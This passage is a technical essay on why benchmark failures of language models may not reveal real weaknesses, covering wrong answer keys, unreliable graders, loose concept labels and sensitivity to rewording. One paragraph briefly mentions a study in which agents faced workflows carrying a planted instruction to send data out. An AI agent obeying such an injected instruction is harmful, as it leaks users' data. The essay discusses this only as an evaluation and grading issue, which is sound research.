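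It is also unclear which problems the scores come from. Fu and colleagues write that they ran Hypogenic on "the failed-problem dataset", which they describe as containing only problems that Llama got wrong five times. Yet they define accuracy as the share of examples whose "correct/incorrect" labels fit the hypothesis, and in their prompts they ask what distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones. That only makes sense if the data also included correct answers, but they don't report how many.

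If Hypogenic saw only failures, the scores cannot identify a weakness. Every label would be "wrong", and a model that answered "wrong" every time would score 100%. A concept might seem to explain many failures simply because it is common in MATH. To find out whether Llama is worse at a concept than at mathematics in general, we need to know how common the concept is among all the problems:

$$\frac{P(\text{fail}\mid\text{concept})}{P(\text{fail})} = \frac{P(\text{concept}\mid\text{fail})}{P(\text{concept})}$$

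Suppose a model fails 200 of 1,000 problems, and 60 of the 200 involve modular arithmetic. Those failures alone don't show whether the model does worse on modular arithmetic than on other problems. If 300 of the 1,000 problems involve it, the model fails 20% of them, the same as its overall rate. If only 100 do, it fails 60% of them, three times its overall rate.

If the data did include successes, the meaning of 0.823 depends on how many. With equal numbers of successes and failures, always predicting the same outcome would score 0.5, well below 0.823. But if 77% of the answers were correct, as in Meta's figure for MATH, calling every answer correct would score 0.77.

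A score well above the base rate might have little to do with the hypothesis. The model that made the predictions saw each problem with Llama's answer and was prompted to think step by step about whether the answer was right. GPT-4.1-mini, which supplied the hypotheses in the table, could often have checked the answer by solving the problem itself. To measure what a hypothesis adds, we would have to compare its score with the same model's score without a hypothesis.

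Zhou and colleagues made this comparison for their own tasks. Claude 2.1 picked the more popular of two headlines 59.0% of the time without any hypothesis and 61.3% of the time with hypotheses from Hypogenic, so most of its accuracy did not depend on the hypotheses. For fake hotel reviews, the gain was much larger, from 31.0% to 75.3%. They left mathematics out of their tests because its hypotheses are hard to express in ordinary language, and they warned that a model's predictions may not reflect how good a hypothesis is.

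### What five failures in a row prove

Fu and colleagues argue that a problem that Llama fails five times out of five is unlikely to be a case of bad luck and more likely reflects a systematic weakness. Five attempts do filter out much of the luck. If Llama solves a problem half the time, the chance of five failures in a row is only 3%. But if it solves a problem 20% of the time, the chance is

$$(1-0.2)^5 = 0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

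Of 100 such problems, about 33 would end up in the failed set, and Llama would solve six or seven of those on a sixth attempt. Five straight failures rule out a solve rate above 45% at 95% confidence, but they don't show that the model can't solve the problem.

Repetition also doesn't remove causes of failure that all five attempts share, such as the problem's wording, its answer key and the steps it requires. Llama will almost always be marked wrong five times on a problem with a wrong answer key, whereas a problem it solves half the time will usually be excluded. Keeping only repeated failures therefore makes faulty problems a larger share of the data than they were in the benchmark.

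The settings used to generate Llama's answers are another shared cause. Fu and colleagues used a repetition penalty of 1.2 on both MATH and the new problems. A repetition penalty makes a model less likely to reuse tokens (the words and word fragments it builds text from) that have already appeared. Fu and colleagues describe their settings as the recommended ones for the model, but Together AI's *Where can I locate the default parameter values for a specific model?* (2025) lists only two defaults for Llama 3.3, a temperature of 0.6 and a top_p of 0.9, which both control the output's randomness. The sample code on Hugging Face's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct* page sets no repetition penalty either.

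Ginart, Kodali and colleagues (2025) explain in *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* that too high a penalty stops a model from using common tokens it needs, such as spaces and full stops. Mathematics also needs a lot of repetition. A model listing the squares modulo 23 has to write the same digits and symbols repeatedly, and a penalty could push it towards a wrong digit because the right one has already appeared. This would do more harm in long calculations than in short ones, which would fit the high solve rates on the simpler sets.

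Nobody has tested this explanation for Llama's failures. Ginart and colleagues studied two other models, and they don't say that a penalty of 1.2 is too high. Testing the explanation would only require rerunning the same problems with the penalty set to 1, which turns it off.

### Hypotheses about wording and length

The study shows that an automatic pipeline can produce new problems that are hard for a particular model, which is useful to anyone who needs test problems. With these settings, Llama probably fails a large share of problems like the 20 on modular arithmetic. That is a good reason to look more closely at Llama's number theory, but it doesn't show that Llama lacks the concept.

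Fu and colleagues propose to separate the causes by prompting Hypogenic to produce hypotheses about wording or solution length instead of concepts. We could then at least compare the rival explanations, but Hypogenic would still score them only by how well they predict failures on existing problems.

The invented benchmark from the previous section, where length alone accounts for the extra failures in number theory, illustrates the difficulty. Predicting failure for every long item and success for every short one is right for 140 of the 200 items, or 70%. Predicting failure for every number theory item and success for the rest is right for 62%, although the topic makes no difference. The model solves 140 of the 200 items, so predicting success every time is also right for 70%. By this measure, a prediction based on the true cause is no more accurate than one based on no hypothesis.

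Researchers who study hypothesis generation know that accuracy is not enough to judge a hypothesis. *HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists what makes a good hypothesis among the field's unsolved problems. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) notes that real observational data do not show what would happen if someone intervened, so its benchmark uses artificial data with 351 planted mechanisms, some of which involve mediators. A version of Hypogenic that considered length and wording could be tested in a similar way, on simulated results in which length is the planted cause and a concept is only correlated with it.

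Testing Llama on new problems would be more informative than forming new hypotheses about the old ones. The pipeline already generates problems on request, so it could write short and long problems on both modular arithmetic and another topic. If Llama solved the short problems and failed the long ones on both topics, length would be the better explanation. This experiment would need larger sets, about 80 problems in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the solve rate from 80% to 60%. A test of wording would compare Llama's results on an original problem and a reworded version, with repeated attempts at the original to show how much the results vary by chance.

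## Failures produced by the answer key, the grader or the label

Before asking why a model failed an item, we have to check that it did fail and that the item tests the concept it is labeled with. If the answer key is wrong, a correct solution counts as a failure in every version of the question, so we can't learn anything about that item by varying its wording or length. A faulty grader can reject good answers to sound questions, and a wrong or overly broad label can count a real failure against the wrong concept.

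### Wrong answer keys

Even very easy benchmarks contain wrong answers in their keys. One item in SVAMP, a set of elementary word problems, describes 14 bags with equal numbers of cookies, mentions 28 cookies and 86 candies in total, and asks how many bags of cookies there are. The answer in the key is 2, the number of cookies in each bag.

In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) audited samples from fifteen older benchmarks. They gave each question to several leading models of the time and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They removed badly written questions, corrected wrong answer keys, and calculated the share of the models' errors that came from these faults.

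| Benchmark | Questions in sample | Removed | Keys corrected | Errors due to faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (word problems) | 300 | 27 | 3 | 77% |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 300 | 26 | 1 | 48% |
| MMLU (high-school mathematics) | 270 | 2 | 0 | 5% |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 250 | 41 | 6 | 77% |

In high-school mathematics, nearly all the errors were the models' own, so an audit can also confirm that failures are real. The large gap TIDE found between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 on large-number computation also comes from DROP. Faulty items may not explain that gap, since both models were graded against the same answer keys, but someone should read the items on that leaf before concluding that GPT-5.4 is bad at large numbers.

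This method misses a faulty item if every model gives the answer in the key. Such items add no false failures, so they matter little for a list of weaknesses. Auditors also make mistakes. Vendrow and colleagues reviewed 100 items that human experts had already checked for another project and disagreed with the experts on one, where an expert had replaced a correct answer with a wrong one.

Many questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions, have faults. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had experts assess each question, its answer and its reference solution, and compared the answer with models' repeated attempts. Only 668 items passed unchanged. Two teams of experts then independently proposed repairs, and other experts made the final choice. This produced 1,143 repaired items and left 689 of uncertain validity.

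Among the mathematics items that did not pass the first check, 59.6% of the answer keys were valid and 36.8% were wrong. If mathematics items failed that check at the benchmark's overall rate of 73%, about 27% of all the mathematics keys would be wrong.

One of the wrong keys was for an item on speculative decoding, in which a draft model proposes tokens and a target model accepts or rejects them. The item asked for the expected acceptance rate when the two models are identical. The original key gave a rate below 1 because different ways of running the calculation on a chip produce slightly different numbers. In theory the rate is exactly 1, so a model that understood the concept lost the point.

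Zhai and colleagues retested seven models, now a generation or more old, on the items whose question or answer they had corrected. All seven scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher; GPT-5.2 rose from 14.4% to 52.5%. The gains were largest in physics and in biology and medicine, and smaller in chemistry and computer science, so the original keys also distorted comparisons between subjects. Some of the gain may be artificial, because the team used models' answers to help choose which items to re-examine, and models proposed some of the repairs. The new keys may therefore favour answers that models tend to give.

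When wrong keys are concentrated in one topic, they can create a weakness that does not exist. Suppose a model truly solves a share $p$ of the items in two topics, and the shares of wrong keys are $w_1$ and $w_2$. If the model never happens to give the wrong answer in the key, its recorded solve rates are $p(1-w_1)$ and $p(1-w_2)$, and the gap between them is

$$p\,(w_1 - w_2)$$

In an invented example, 12 of 100 number theory keys are wrong, but only 2 of 100 on other topics.

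| True solve rate | Recorded, number theory | Recorded, other topics | Ratio of failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 86% | 96% | 3.5 |
| 50% | 44% | 49% | 1.1 |

The strong model seems to fail 3.5 times as often in number theory, but 12 of its 14 failures there come from wrong answers in the key. With an accuracy threshold of 95%, the slice would still count as significantly weak under EvalTree's binomial test, with a p-value of about 0.0005. For the weaker model, the same wrong answers create a gap of only five points between two failure rates that are both above 50%.

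Strong models are often in this position on older benchmarks. Top scores on MATH-500 leave only four to nine failures out of 500, so a handful of wrong answer keys could account for most of them. Adding more items with the same share of wrong keys would only make the false weakness look more certain. The false weakness would also recur on held-out items from the same benchmark, so it would pass the test that Chen and colleagues used for TIDE.

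Correcting answer keys can also reveal real weaknesses. After their audit, Vendrow and colleagues noticed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, sometimes rounded up a division result that was already a whole number. In one problem, a school with 67 classrooms of 66 students needs buses with six seats each. The model correctly calculated 737 but answered 738. On new problems of this type whose answers were prime numbers, it made the same mistake 20% of the time. A concept label such as "division" would not have revealed this pattern.

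### Graders that reward something else

A grader can be a program, a second language model or a group of people, such as the voters on Chatbot Arena. Zeng and colleagues built an EvalTree for the requests there and ranked 64 models at each node by Elo score, a rating calculated from wins and losses. At a node for "inclusive, ethical, and strategic communication" in sensitive contexts, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 ranked well below Zephyr-7B-β and Alpaca 13B, two small and much weaker models.

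A moderation tool flagged 19.5% of the requests at this node as toxic, compared with 4.7% across the whole benchmark. Zeng and colleagues then looked at pairs in which only one answer was toxic, often because the other model had refused. Voters preferred the toxic answer in 86.8% of these pairs at this node, compared with 50.9% across the benchmark.

The node's percentages are consistent with 38 pairs, with 33 votes for the toxic answer, four ties and one vote for the other answer. The 95% interval for the toxic answer's share is 73% to 94%, so the preference is clear despite the small sample. GPT-4's low rank therefore reflects its refusals at least in part, and is weak evidence of how well it communicates. Recalculating the ranking without the toxic requests would show how much of the gap remains.

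Language models can also be unreliable graders. Saban tested agents, models that act through software tools, on workflows containing a malicious instruction to send data out. For one type of attack, a judge model marked the attack as successful in 73% to 100% of runs, depending on the agent. The test environment recorded no network commands, because the agents had described the malicious script but had not run it.

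A simple grading program that rejects correct answers because of their format can make a model seem more sensitive to a question's wording than it is.

### Labels that do not fit the items

Moayeri and colleagues tested the skill labels GPT-4o extracted from its own solutions. They mixed each item's labels with an equal number of skills drawn at random from other items, then asked three models which skills were relevant to the item. The models accepted 94.1% of GPT-4o's labels, and in a smaller human check of 640 skills the figure was 95.7%. The labels were about as accurate on items GPT-4o had answered wrongly, which matters because a weakness profile depends on items that models fail.

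If 6% of the items in a slice do not need the skill, those items can shift the slice's solve rate by at most six points, much less than the reported 18- and 19-point gaps between models.

But relevance is a weak requirement for a label. Most skills drawn at random will have nothing to do with the item, so the test rarely required a fine distinction, such as modular arithmetic versus divisibility. Moayeri and colleagues also acknowledge that the labels may be incomplete, so an item's labels can all be relevant and still omit the skill that the model lacks.

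The labels also overlap. GPT-4o produced about 690,000 labels for 46,000 items, or about 15 per item, partly because the prompt asked for each skill at several levels of detail. One failure can therefore count against many slices, and a few hard items can make a whole group of related skills look weak.

Many labels were too narrow to be useful. Of the 128,000 different labels GPT-4o assigned, only 278 covered at least 100 items. Merging near-duplicates such as "trigonometry" and "trigonometric calculation" raised that number to 332, so at least 54 skills had fallen short of 100 items only because GPT-4o had given them several names.

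A label that is too broad counts things a model can do as weaknesses. One of the ten weaknesses that Zeng and colleagues planted in their simulation was the use of Vieta's formulas, which relate a polynomial's roots to its coefficients. QualEval reported a weakness in linear, polynomial and quadratic equations in general. On average, only 35% of the items under each of QualEval's ten reported weaknesses involved any planted weakness, compared with 71% for EvalTree.

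FailureScope relies much less on topics, because it groups items mainly by which models fail them. Saban started with 2,664 items from six benchmarks and kept the 1,253 that at least one of four leading models had failed. The method sorted these into 25 groups. According to Saban, 86.7% of the groups included items from more than one benchmark, compared with 40% when the grouping used only the items' text. (The 86.7% matches 13 groups out of 15 but no whole number out of 25, so it may come from an earlier version with 15 groups.)

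This suggests that benchmark and topic names are a poor guide to which items models fail together. However, the groups are loose, with a silhouette score of only 0.119 on a scale from −1 to 1. In an earlier version with 15 groups, a second model checked ten items from each group and judged that only 54.7% matched their group's description.

Saban argues that the groups are still much better than chance, but the test behind this claim is too easy to pass. In a repeat run that scored 0.140, shuffling each model's results across the items reduced the score to −0.085 on average, and none of 1,000 shuffles came close to 0.140. Saban kept the original groups for the shuffled data instead of searching for new ones. Even groups found in random data would fit that data better than a shuffled copy of it.

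The results also point to a grading fault. All four leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet, supposedly failed 356 of 500 items from MMLU and 453 of 500 from MBPP, a set of programming tasks. Yet Vendrow and colleagues reported that the best models had scored above 90% on MMLU by early 2025. On one group of business governance questions, GPT-5.4 had a failure rate of 96%, compared with 7% for Llama 3 70B, a much weaker model.

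Saban took the Llama results from a public archive and graded GPT-5.4 separately, so the most likely explanation is that Saban's grader misread the newer models' answers. Such misreading could also explain why some groups of items mix MMLU questions with programming tasks. If the grader rejects every leading model's answers to an MMLU question and a programming task, the two items have nearly the same pattern of failures.

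### What to check first

The simplest check is to read the failed items. In the invented example, the strong model has 14 recorded failures in number theory and four elsewhere, so one person could work through all 18. With the wrong keys corrected, the model solves 98% of the items in both groups, so the apparent weakness in number theory disappears. Both groups need the same check, because correcting keys only in the suspicious group would raise only that group's score and could hide a real weakness.

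When there are too many failures to read, a good place to start is the items where several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the key. Zhai and colleagues used disagreement between models and keys to flag items for experts, but did not treat agreement among models as proof, since models can share a mistake. Items that a model has written or rewritten need particular care. *RePro* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that three earlier rewriting methods produced correct keys for only 80% to 87% of rewritten MATH items.

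To check the grader, we can compare the model's overall score with published results on the same benchmark. A large unexplained drop, like the one on MMLU in Saban's data, is a reason to read the rejected answers and grade them again by another method. If people or a judge model graded the answers, it helps to separate the items by whatever the graders might be rewarding, such as compliance with toxic requests.

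To check the labels, someone who has seen neither the existing labels nor the test results should list the skills each item requires. We can then recalculate the solve rates with the new labels, and again with broader and narrower versions of them. If a weakness appears under only one of these versions, it may come from where the labeller drew the boundaries between concepts.

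## Failures that depend on how the question is worded

A model can fail a sound, correctly graded item because of its wording. If the wording is the cause, the model should succeed when it gets the same question in other words. A *rewording* changes an item's text but not its meaning or correct answer. To test for this, researchers write several rewordings of each item, check that each one still has the original answer, give the model all the versions, and compare the results item by item.

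An average score is not enough, because gains and losses cancel out. If a model fails ten items it solved before and solves ten it failed before, its score stays the same even though twenty results have changed.

Some well-known tests changed more than the wording. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) mentions GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 benchmark which showed that small symbolic changes or irrelevant clauses can shift models' results a lot. An irrelevant clause doesn't alter the answer, but the model has to work out that it can ignore the clause, which the original question didn't require.

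### BenchDrift

*The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, 2026) automated the rewording test with a program called BenchDrift. One language model writes variants of a problem, a second discards those whose correct answer has changed, and a third grades the tested model's answers. A variant may change the problem's style, names or layout, or retell it from the point of view of a chef or a detective.

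The study covered eight open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters and 500 problems from each of three benchmarks: GSM8K (primary-school word problems), MMLU, and MATH-Hard (harder multi-step problems). Each problem had about 20 variants on average. BenchDrift calls a change from wrong to right *positive drift* and a change from right to wrong *negative drift*. With $N$ problems in total, the two rates are

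$$\text{Pos} = \frac{\text{problems failed as written but solved in at least one variant}}{N}$$

$$\text{Neg} = \frac{\text{problems solved as written but failed in at least one variant}}{N}$$

The best score is the share of problems that the model solves in at least one version, and it equals the ordinary score plus the positive rate. The worst score is the share that the model solves in every version, and it equals the ordinary score minus the negative rate. On GSM8K, Phi-4, a model from 2024, had an ordinary score of 93.4%, a best score of 99.2% and a worst score of 38.2%.

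Replacing the question with a series of smaller questions did the most harm, making the models fail 48.9% of the questions they had previously answered correctly. Rewriting the problem in the style of a computer program made them fail 41.2%, but it also corrected 21.6% of their wrong answers, more than any other change. Adding white space did the least harm, though the models still failed 11.7%. The ranking of changes by harm was largely similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.77 between pairs.

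That agreement could mean that some phrasings are hard for any language model, but it could also arise if some changes tended to make the problem faulty. One GSM8K problem asks for the total thickness of four books on a shelf, which is 188 mm. When the problem was reworded as a series of questions, Phi-4 replied that there was not enough information and was marked wrong. The paper prints an abridged text of that version, which contains only questions and no thicknesses. If the full text also lacked them, Phi-4 was right and the checking model missed a faulty variant. Thakur and colleagues did not have a person check the variants or the grades.

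### What the best and worst scores measure

Suppose a model has a 95% chance of solving any version of any problem, however someone words it. The chance that it solves the original and all 20 variants is

$$0.95^{21} \approx 0.34$$

Although this model is completely insensitive to wording, its worst score would be 34% and its best almost 100%, close to Phi-4's scores. The wide gap between Phi-4's worst and best scores is therefore poor evidence that it is sensitive to wording, though this doesn't show that it is insensitive.

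The range also widens as researchers add variants. When Thakur and colleagues used all the variants, the result changed at least once for 67.2% of problems. A single variant per problem revealed only 30% of these cases, five revealed 74% and ten revealed 93%. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) similarly found that 34 models gave consistent answers to fewer multiple-choice questions with each added rewording, up to five.

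Faulty variants have a similar effect. If 2% of variants have a different answer from the original and the checking model misses them, about a third of problems with 20 variants will contain at least one. Even a perfect model would then have a worst score of about 67%.

Thakur and colleagues also conclude that strong models depend most on the wording they happen to get, because strong models lose far more from rewording than they gain while weak models often gain more than they lose. The difference between negative and positive drift rose almost in a straight line with the ordinary score, with a correlation of 0.98. Much of this is arithmetic. Let $A$ be the ordinary score, $l$ the share of correct answers that rewording breaks, and $g$ the share of wrong answers that it recovers. Then

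$$\text{Neg} - \text{Pos} = A\,l - (1-A)\,g$$

If $l$ and $g$ are both 50% for every model, a model that scores 90% loses 45 points and gains 5, while one scoring 30% loses 15 and gains 35. The two models are equally sensitive, but the stronger one has more correct answers to lose and fewer failures to recover.

Dividing BenchDrift's figures for GSM8K by the number of answers that could have changed gives a different picture.

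| Model | Ordinary score | Lost, of all problems | Lost, of correct answers | Recovered, of all problems | Recovered, of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94.8% | 56.8% | 60% | 4.2% | 81% |
| Phi-4 | 93.4% | 55.2% | 59% | 5.8% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.6% | 63.8% | 77% | 14.8% | 85% |
| Mistral-7B | 48.4% | 45.6% | 94% | 42.8% | 83% |

Phi-4 went from right to wrong after rewording on a larger share of all problems than Mistral-7B, but it lost a much smaller share of the answers it had right. Once the stronger model had a problem right, it was therefore more likely to stay right under every rewording. On MATH-Hard, the strongest model also recovered 83% of its failures through rewording, compared with 41% for the weakest.

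### Stable averages and changing answers

Faghih and colleagues used fewer and milder rewordings and checked them more carefully. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the rewordings and then judged whether each asked for exactly the same information as the original. A second model tested whether the original and the rewording implied each other. Five people compared about 1,250 pairs of questions, and their judgments agreed with the automatic check 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the dataset. The study covered 13 models, two mathematics benchmarks (GSM8K and MATH-500), and two factual ones (SimpleQA and TruthfulQA).

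Rewording the questions usually changed average accuracy by no more than five points. Faghih and colleagues also compared the model's result on each original question with its most common result across the rewordings, and the two differed for up to 23% of questions.

On 129 reworded MATH-500 problems, Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model, failed 18 that it had solved as written and solved 12 that it had failed. Its score fell by less than five points, although 30 results (23%) changed. GPT-4.1 was far steadier on 970 reworded GSM8K problems, where it failed 17 that it had solved and solved 13 that it had failed, so 3% of its results changed.

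The graders for the factual benchmarks marked each response correct, incorrect or not attempted. Qwen3 1.7B's result changed on 23% of TruthfulQA questions, but only about half of these changes were to or from a correct answer. In the rest, the model switched between answering incorrectly and declining to answer.

A model can also be consistent without being competent. For example, a model that always picks the first option will never change its answer when the question is reworded. In the study by Lunardi and colleagues, some of the most consistent models were among the least accurate.

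Several models appear in both of the 2026 studies. Qwen2.5-7B has similar ordinary scores on GSM8K in the two studies, 87.6% in BenchDrift and 91.0% in Faghih and colleagues. The share of problems it solves in every version differs much more. BenchDrift reports 27.6%, while Faghih and colleagues, with about eight rewordings per problem, report 59.6% in one table and 80.3% in another. This share therefore depends heavily on the choice of rewordings, as well as on the model.

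Qwen3-8B solved 93.2% of GSM8K problems in tests by Faghih and colleagues, but only 48.0% in the BenchDrift tests by Thakur and colleagues. Something in the BenchDrift set-up, perhaps a limit that cut answers short, probably made the model fail easy problems. The same thing may have caused much of the model's drift on GSM8K.

### Repeating the same wording

Rewording also seems to recover many failures. GPT-4.1 failed 58 of the GSM8K problems as written, but solved 28 of these in at least one rewording. Faghih and colleagues interpret such successes as latent knowledge that the original wording did not bring out. However, these 58 problems were singled out because GPT-4.1 failed them, and some failures are due to chance. A model that solves a problem half the time will probably solve it within a few more attempts, even with the same wording.

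An invented example shows how large this effect can be. A model can never solve 50 of 100 problems, and it solves each of the other 50 on half of its attempts. On the first attempt it fails about 75 problems, including about 25 that it can solve. If it then tries each failed problem eight more times in the original wording, it will solve nearly all of those 25 at least once, so about a third of the failures will disappear without any rewording. Selecting problems that a model failed several times, as Fu and colleagues did with Llama 3.3, reduces the effect but doesn't remove it.

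The control is to give the model the same wording again, as many times as it gets a reworded version, and compare the two recovery rates:

$$\text{extra recovery} = R_{\text{reworded}} - R_{\text{same}}$$

$R_{\text{reworded}}$ is the share of failed items that the model solves when the question is reworded, and $R_{\text{same}}$ is the share that it solves when it is given the original wording again.

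Neither BenchDrift nor Faghih and colleagues ran this control. Both studies set the models to choose the most probable next token at every step, so the same text should produce the same answer each time. This removes random sampling, but when a model is nearly as likely to get a problem wrong as right, almost any change to the text may still change the result. Extra white space made 11.7% of correct answers wrong, which suggests how often this happens. For a fair comparison, the model should answer both the original and the rewordings with random sampling switched on and a fresh sample for each attempt.

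Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, did run the control, but on models that grade text instead of solving problems. They gave 25 models 880 items under two differently worded instructions, and repeated each instruction unchanged. For each model, they measured how often its answers agreed across the two wordings and subtracted how often they agreed when the same wording was repeated.

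DeepSeek V4 Flash shows why the subtraction matters. When it rated summaries for coherence on a scale from one to five, its ratings matched 62% of the time under the two instructions and 67% of the time when the instruction was identical, so the 38% mismatch can't all be blamed on the wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues set aside any result where a model's answers to an identical instruction match less than 90% of the time, because that much noise can hide a real effect. They therefore don't conclude that wording has little effect on this model.

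Other models were much steadier when the instruction stayed the same, so the effect of wording is clear. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the same coherence rating 92% of the time under an identical instruction and 74% of the time under a reworded one. For judging whether a statement was true, the figures were 99% and 96%. Gemini 3.7 Flash's consistency fell by six points on coherence and by less than two on factual statements. Some models released in 2026 are therefore still sensitive to wording, though far more when judging a matter of degree than when answering a yes-or-no question.

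These results may not carry over to problem solving, where a model has to work out an answer instead of choosing from a few labels. BenchDrift and Faghih et al. both tested problem solving, but not with the leading models of 2026. Their results suggest that larger models are affected less on easy benchmarks. Among the Qwen3 models, the share of GSM8K results that changed fell from 18% for the smallest to 4% for the largest, and letting the models reason at length usually reduced it further.

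A leading model may be less steady on a benchmark where it still fails many items, because it will have more borderline cases there.

### How much of the effect comes from grading

Some apparent sensitivity to wording is a fault in the grading. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 versions of the instructions. A common method of grading multiple-choice questions ignores what the model writes and compares the probabilities it assigns to the options. With this method, Gemma-2, a small model from Google, scored between 25% and 90% on the science benchmark ARC-Challenge depending on the instructions, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model graded the meaning of the written answers instead, the standard deviation fell to half a point.

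Model rankings also became more stable. For the four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average rank correlation between versions of the instructions rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On MATH, the grading program already recognised equivalent expressions, and grading with a language model instead made almost no difference.

Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid grading. Their evidence is strong for average scores and rankings, but weaker for individual questions. They had people grade the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 versions. GPT-4.1-mini was either always right or always wrong on only 68% of the MATH questions, and Gemma-2 on 52% of those from GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Because people graded these answers, rigid grading can't explain why correctness changed between versions. The changes fit Faghih and colleagues'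 results, where averages stay stable while individual results change.

The study varied only the instructions around the question, such as how to format the answer, so it can't show how models respond when the question itself is reworded.

The 2026 studies largely avoid rigid grading. Thakur and colleagues graded answers with a language model that accepts "12", "twelve" and "a dozen" as the same answer. Faghih and colleagues treated equivalent numbers such as 0.25 and 1/4 as equal, and for factual questions they required at least three of four grading models to agree. Format mismatches are therefore unlikely to explain most of the changes they found.

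The measured loss depends partly on which models check the variants and grade the answers. When Thakur and colleagues kept the program's variants but replaced those models, average negative drift fell by about a fifth, from 45.9% to 36.2% of problems. The order of the eight tested models from least to most fragile hardly changed, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the size of the effect.

A small study, *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025), found that two 7-billion-parameter models lost 6 to 10 points on ARC when another model reworded the questions. Wording may not explain the whole drop. Navarro Carranza acknowledges that the strict answer format seems to have caused some errors and that some rewordings added or dropped information. The models may also have memorised the original questions from their training data and failed to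 recognise the reworded versions.

### When rewriting changes the problem

A reworded problem may have a different answer from the original, or none. To measure how much imperfect rewordings affected their results, Faghih and colleagues added a stricter check on GSM8K that kept a rewording only if GPT-5 also accepted it. The share of changed results fell from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1. The stricter check made little difference for weak models. A large share of the few changes in a strong model's results may therefore come from faulty rewordings, so someone should read those rewordings before attributing the changes to wording.

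Faulty rewrites are also more common for hard problems. Zhou and colleagues, who built RePro, found that two earlier rewriting methods produced a correct answer key for about 90% of problems at the two easiest levels of MATH, but only 75% to 80% at the two hardest. A slice with many hard problems would have a larger share of faulty rewrites than the rest of the benchmark. After rewording, more of a model's right answers on that slice would seem to become wrong, and fewer of its wrong answers would seem to become right, even if wording affected every topic equally.

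RePro avoids wrong answer keys by translating each rewritten problem into Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check proofs. It keeps a problem only if a program finds a proof of the answer and Lean accepts it. People who checked 600 of the kept problems found no errors. But the method kept 92% of problems at the easiest level of MATH and only 34% at the hardest, and it produced no usable rewrites from 30 problems in AIME, a harder competition. The problems it keeps are therefore not a fair sample of hard problems, which are the most likely to appear in a strong model's list of weaknesses.

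RePro changes the numbers in a problem and sometimes the story, so it does not test rewording alone. In one example, two notebooks with 50 pages each for $5 become four sketchbooks with 80 sheets each for $16. Many of the small models it tested did worse on the rewritten problems, and Qwen2-1.5B lost 21 points at the easiest level. The loss in accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how much the text had changed (−0.03). It was weakly correlated with the length of the new solution (0.17), so some of the new problems may have required more work.

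Some models did better on the rewritten problems, and the examples show how wording could cause a failure. In one original problem, the quadratics $16x^2 + 36x + 56$ and $(mx+n)^2$, with $m$ and $n$ positive, "differ only in their constant term", and the task is to find $mn$. The model has to infer that the other coefficients match, so $2mn = 36$ and $mn = 18$. The rewritten version uses different numbers and states that the coefficients of $x^2$ and $x$ are identical, so the model can do the same algebra without first working out what the condition means.

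If a model failed the first version repeatedly and solved the second reliably, we could conclude that it can match coefficients but struggles with the phrase. That would count as a weakness in algebra only if we include reading such conditions in the concept. Zhou and colleagues picked their examples from problems that models solved only after rewriting, and they didn't test the original wording again, so some of the improvements may be luck.

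### Comparing recovery inside and outside the slice

Even a real effect of wording may not explain why a model does badly on one concept. If rewording helps equally on every topic, the model is sensitive to wording in general, and its low score on number theory needs another explanation. The decisive question is whether rewording recovers more failures inside the slice than outside it, once we subtract what repetition alone recovers:

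$$D = (R_{\text{reworded}} - R_{\text{same}})_{\text{inside}} - (R_{\text{reworded}} - R_{\text{same}})_{\text{outside}}$$

In an invented example, a model fails 200 number theory items and 200 items on other topics. It then tries each item once more in the original wording and once in a reworded version.

| | Failed at first | Solved, same wording | Solved, reworded | Extra recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
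| Number theory | 200 | 50 (25%) | 90 (45%) | 20 points |
| Other topics | 200 | 40 (20%) | 50 (25%) | 5 points |

The model solves 45% of the failed number theory items after rewording, but it would have solved 25% on a second attempt without rewording. Rewording therefore adds 20 points, compared with 5 points on other topics, so $D$ is 15 points. Wording seems to be a particular problem in number theory, although more than half of the failed items there remain unsolved after rewording.

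If the model had solved 80 of the reworded items on other topics, the extra recovery would have been 20 points in both groups and $D$ would have been zero. The model would still be sensitive to wording, but no more so in number theory than elsewhere.

The 15 points have a margin of error of about ±12 if we treat all attempts as independent. With only 42 failures inside the slice and 18 outside, as in the earlier invented benchmark, the margin would be about ±34. More attempts per item would reduce the part of the error that comes from luck, but they can't make up for having few items.

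Rewording can also turn successes into failures, and we need to count those too. Suppose the 200 number theory failures come from 500 items, so the model solved 300 at first. If rewording recovers 90 failures but loses 90 successes, the score stays at 60%, because different items are now hard but the slice is no easier overall. If it loses only 50 successes, the score rises to 68%. If the model solves 80% of items on other topics both before and after rewording, that rise narrows the gap between number theory and the other topics from 20 points to 12, so the original wording accounts for about 8 points of the gap.

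This calculation uses every item, which avoids selecting items because the model failed them. But people usually investigate a slice because its score was low, and part of that low score may have been bad luck. The model should therefore attempt the original items again, with the new score as the baseline.

None of the studies above reports $D$. Thakur and colleagues have published their variants, and MMLU's questions have subject labels, so anyone could compare MMLU's subjects after running the repeated attempts at the original wording.

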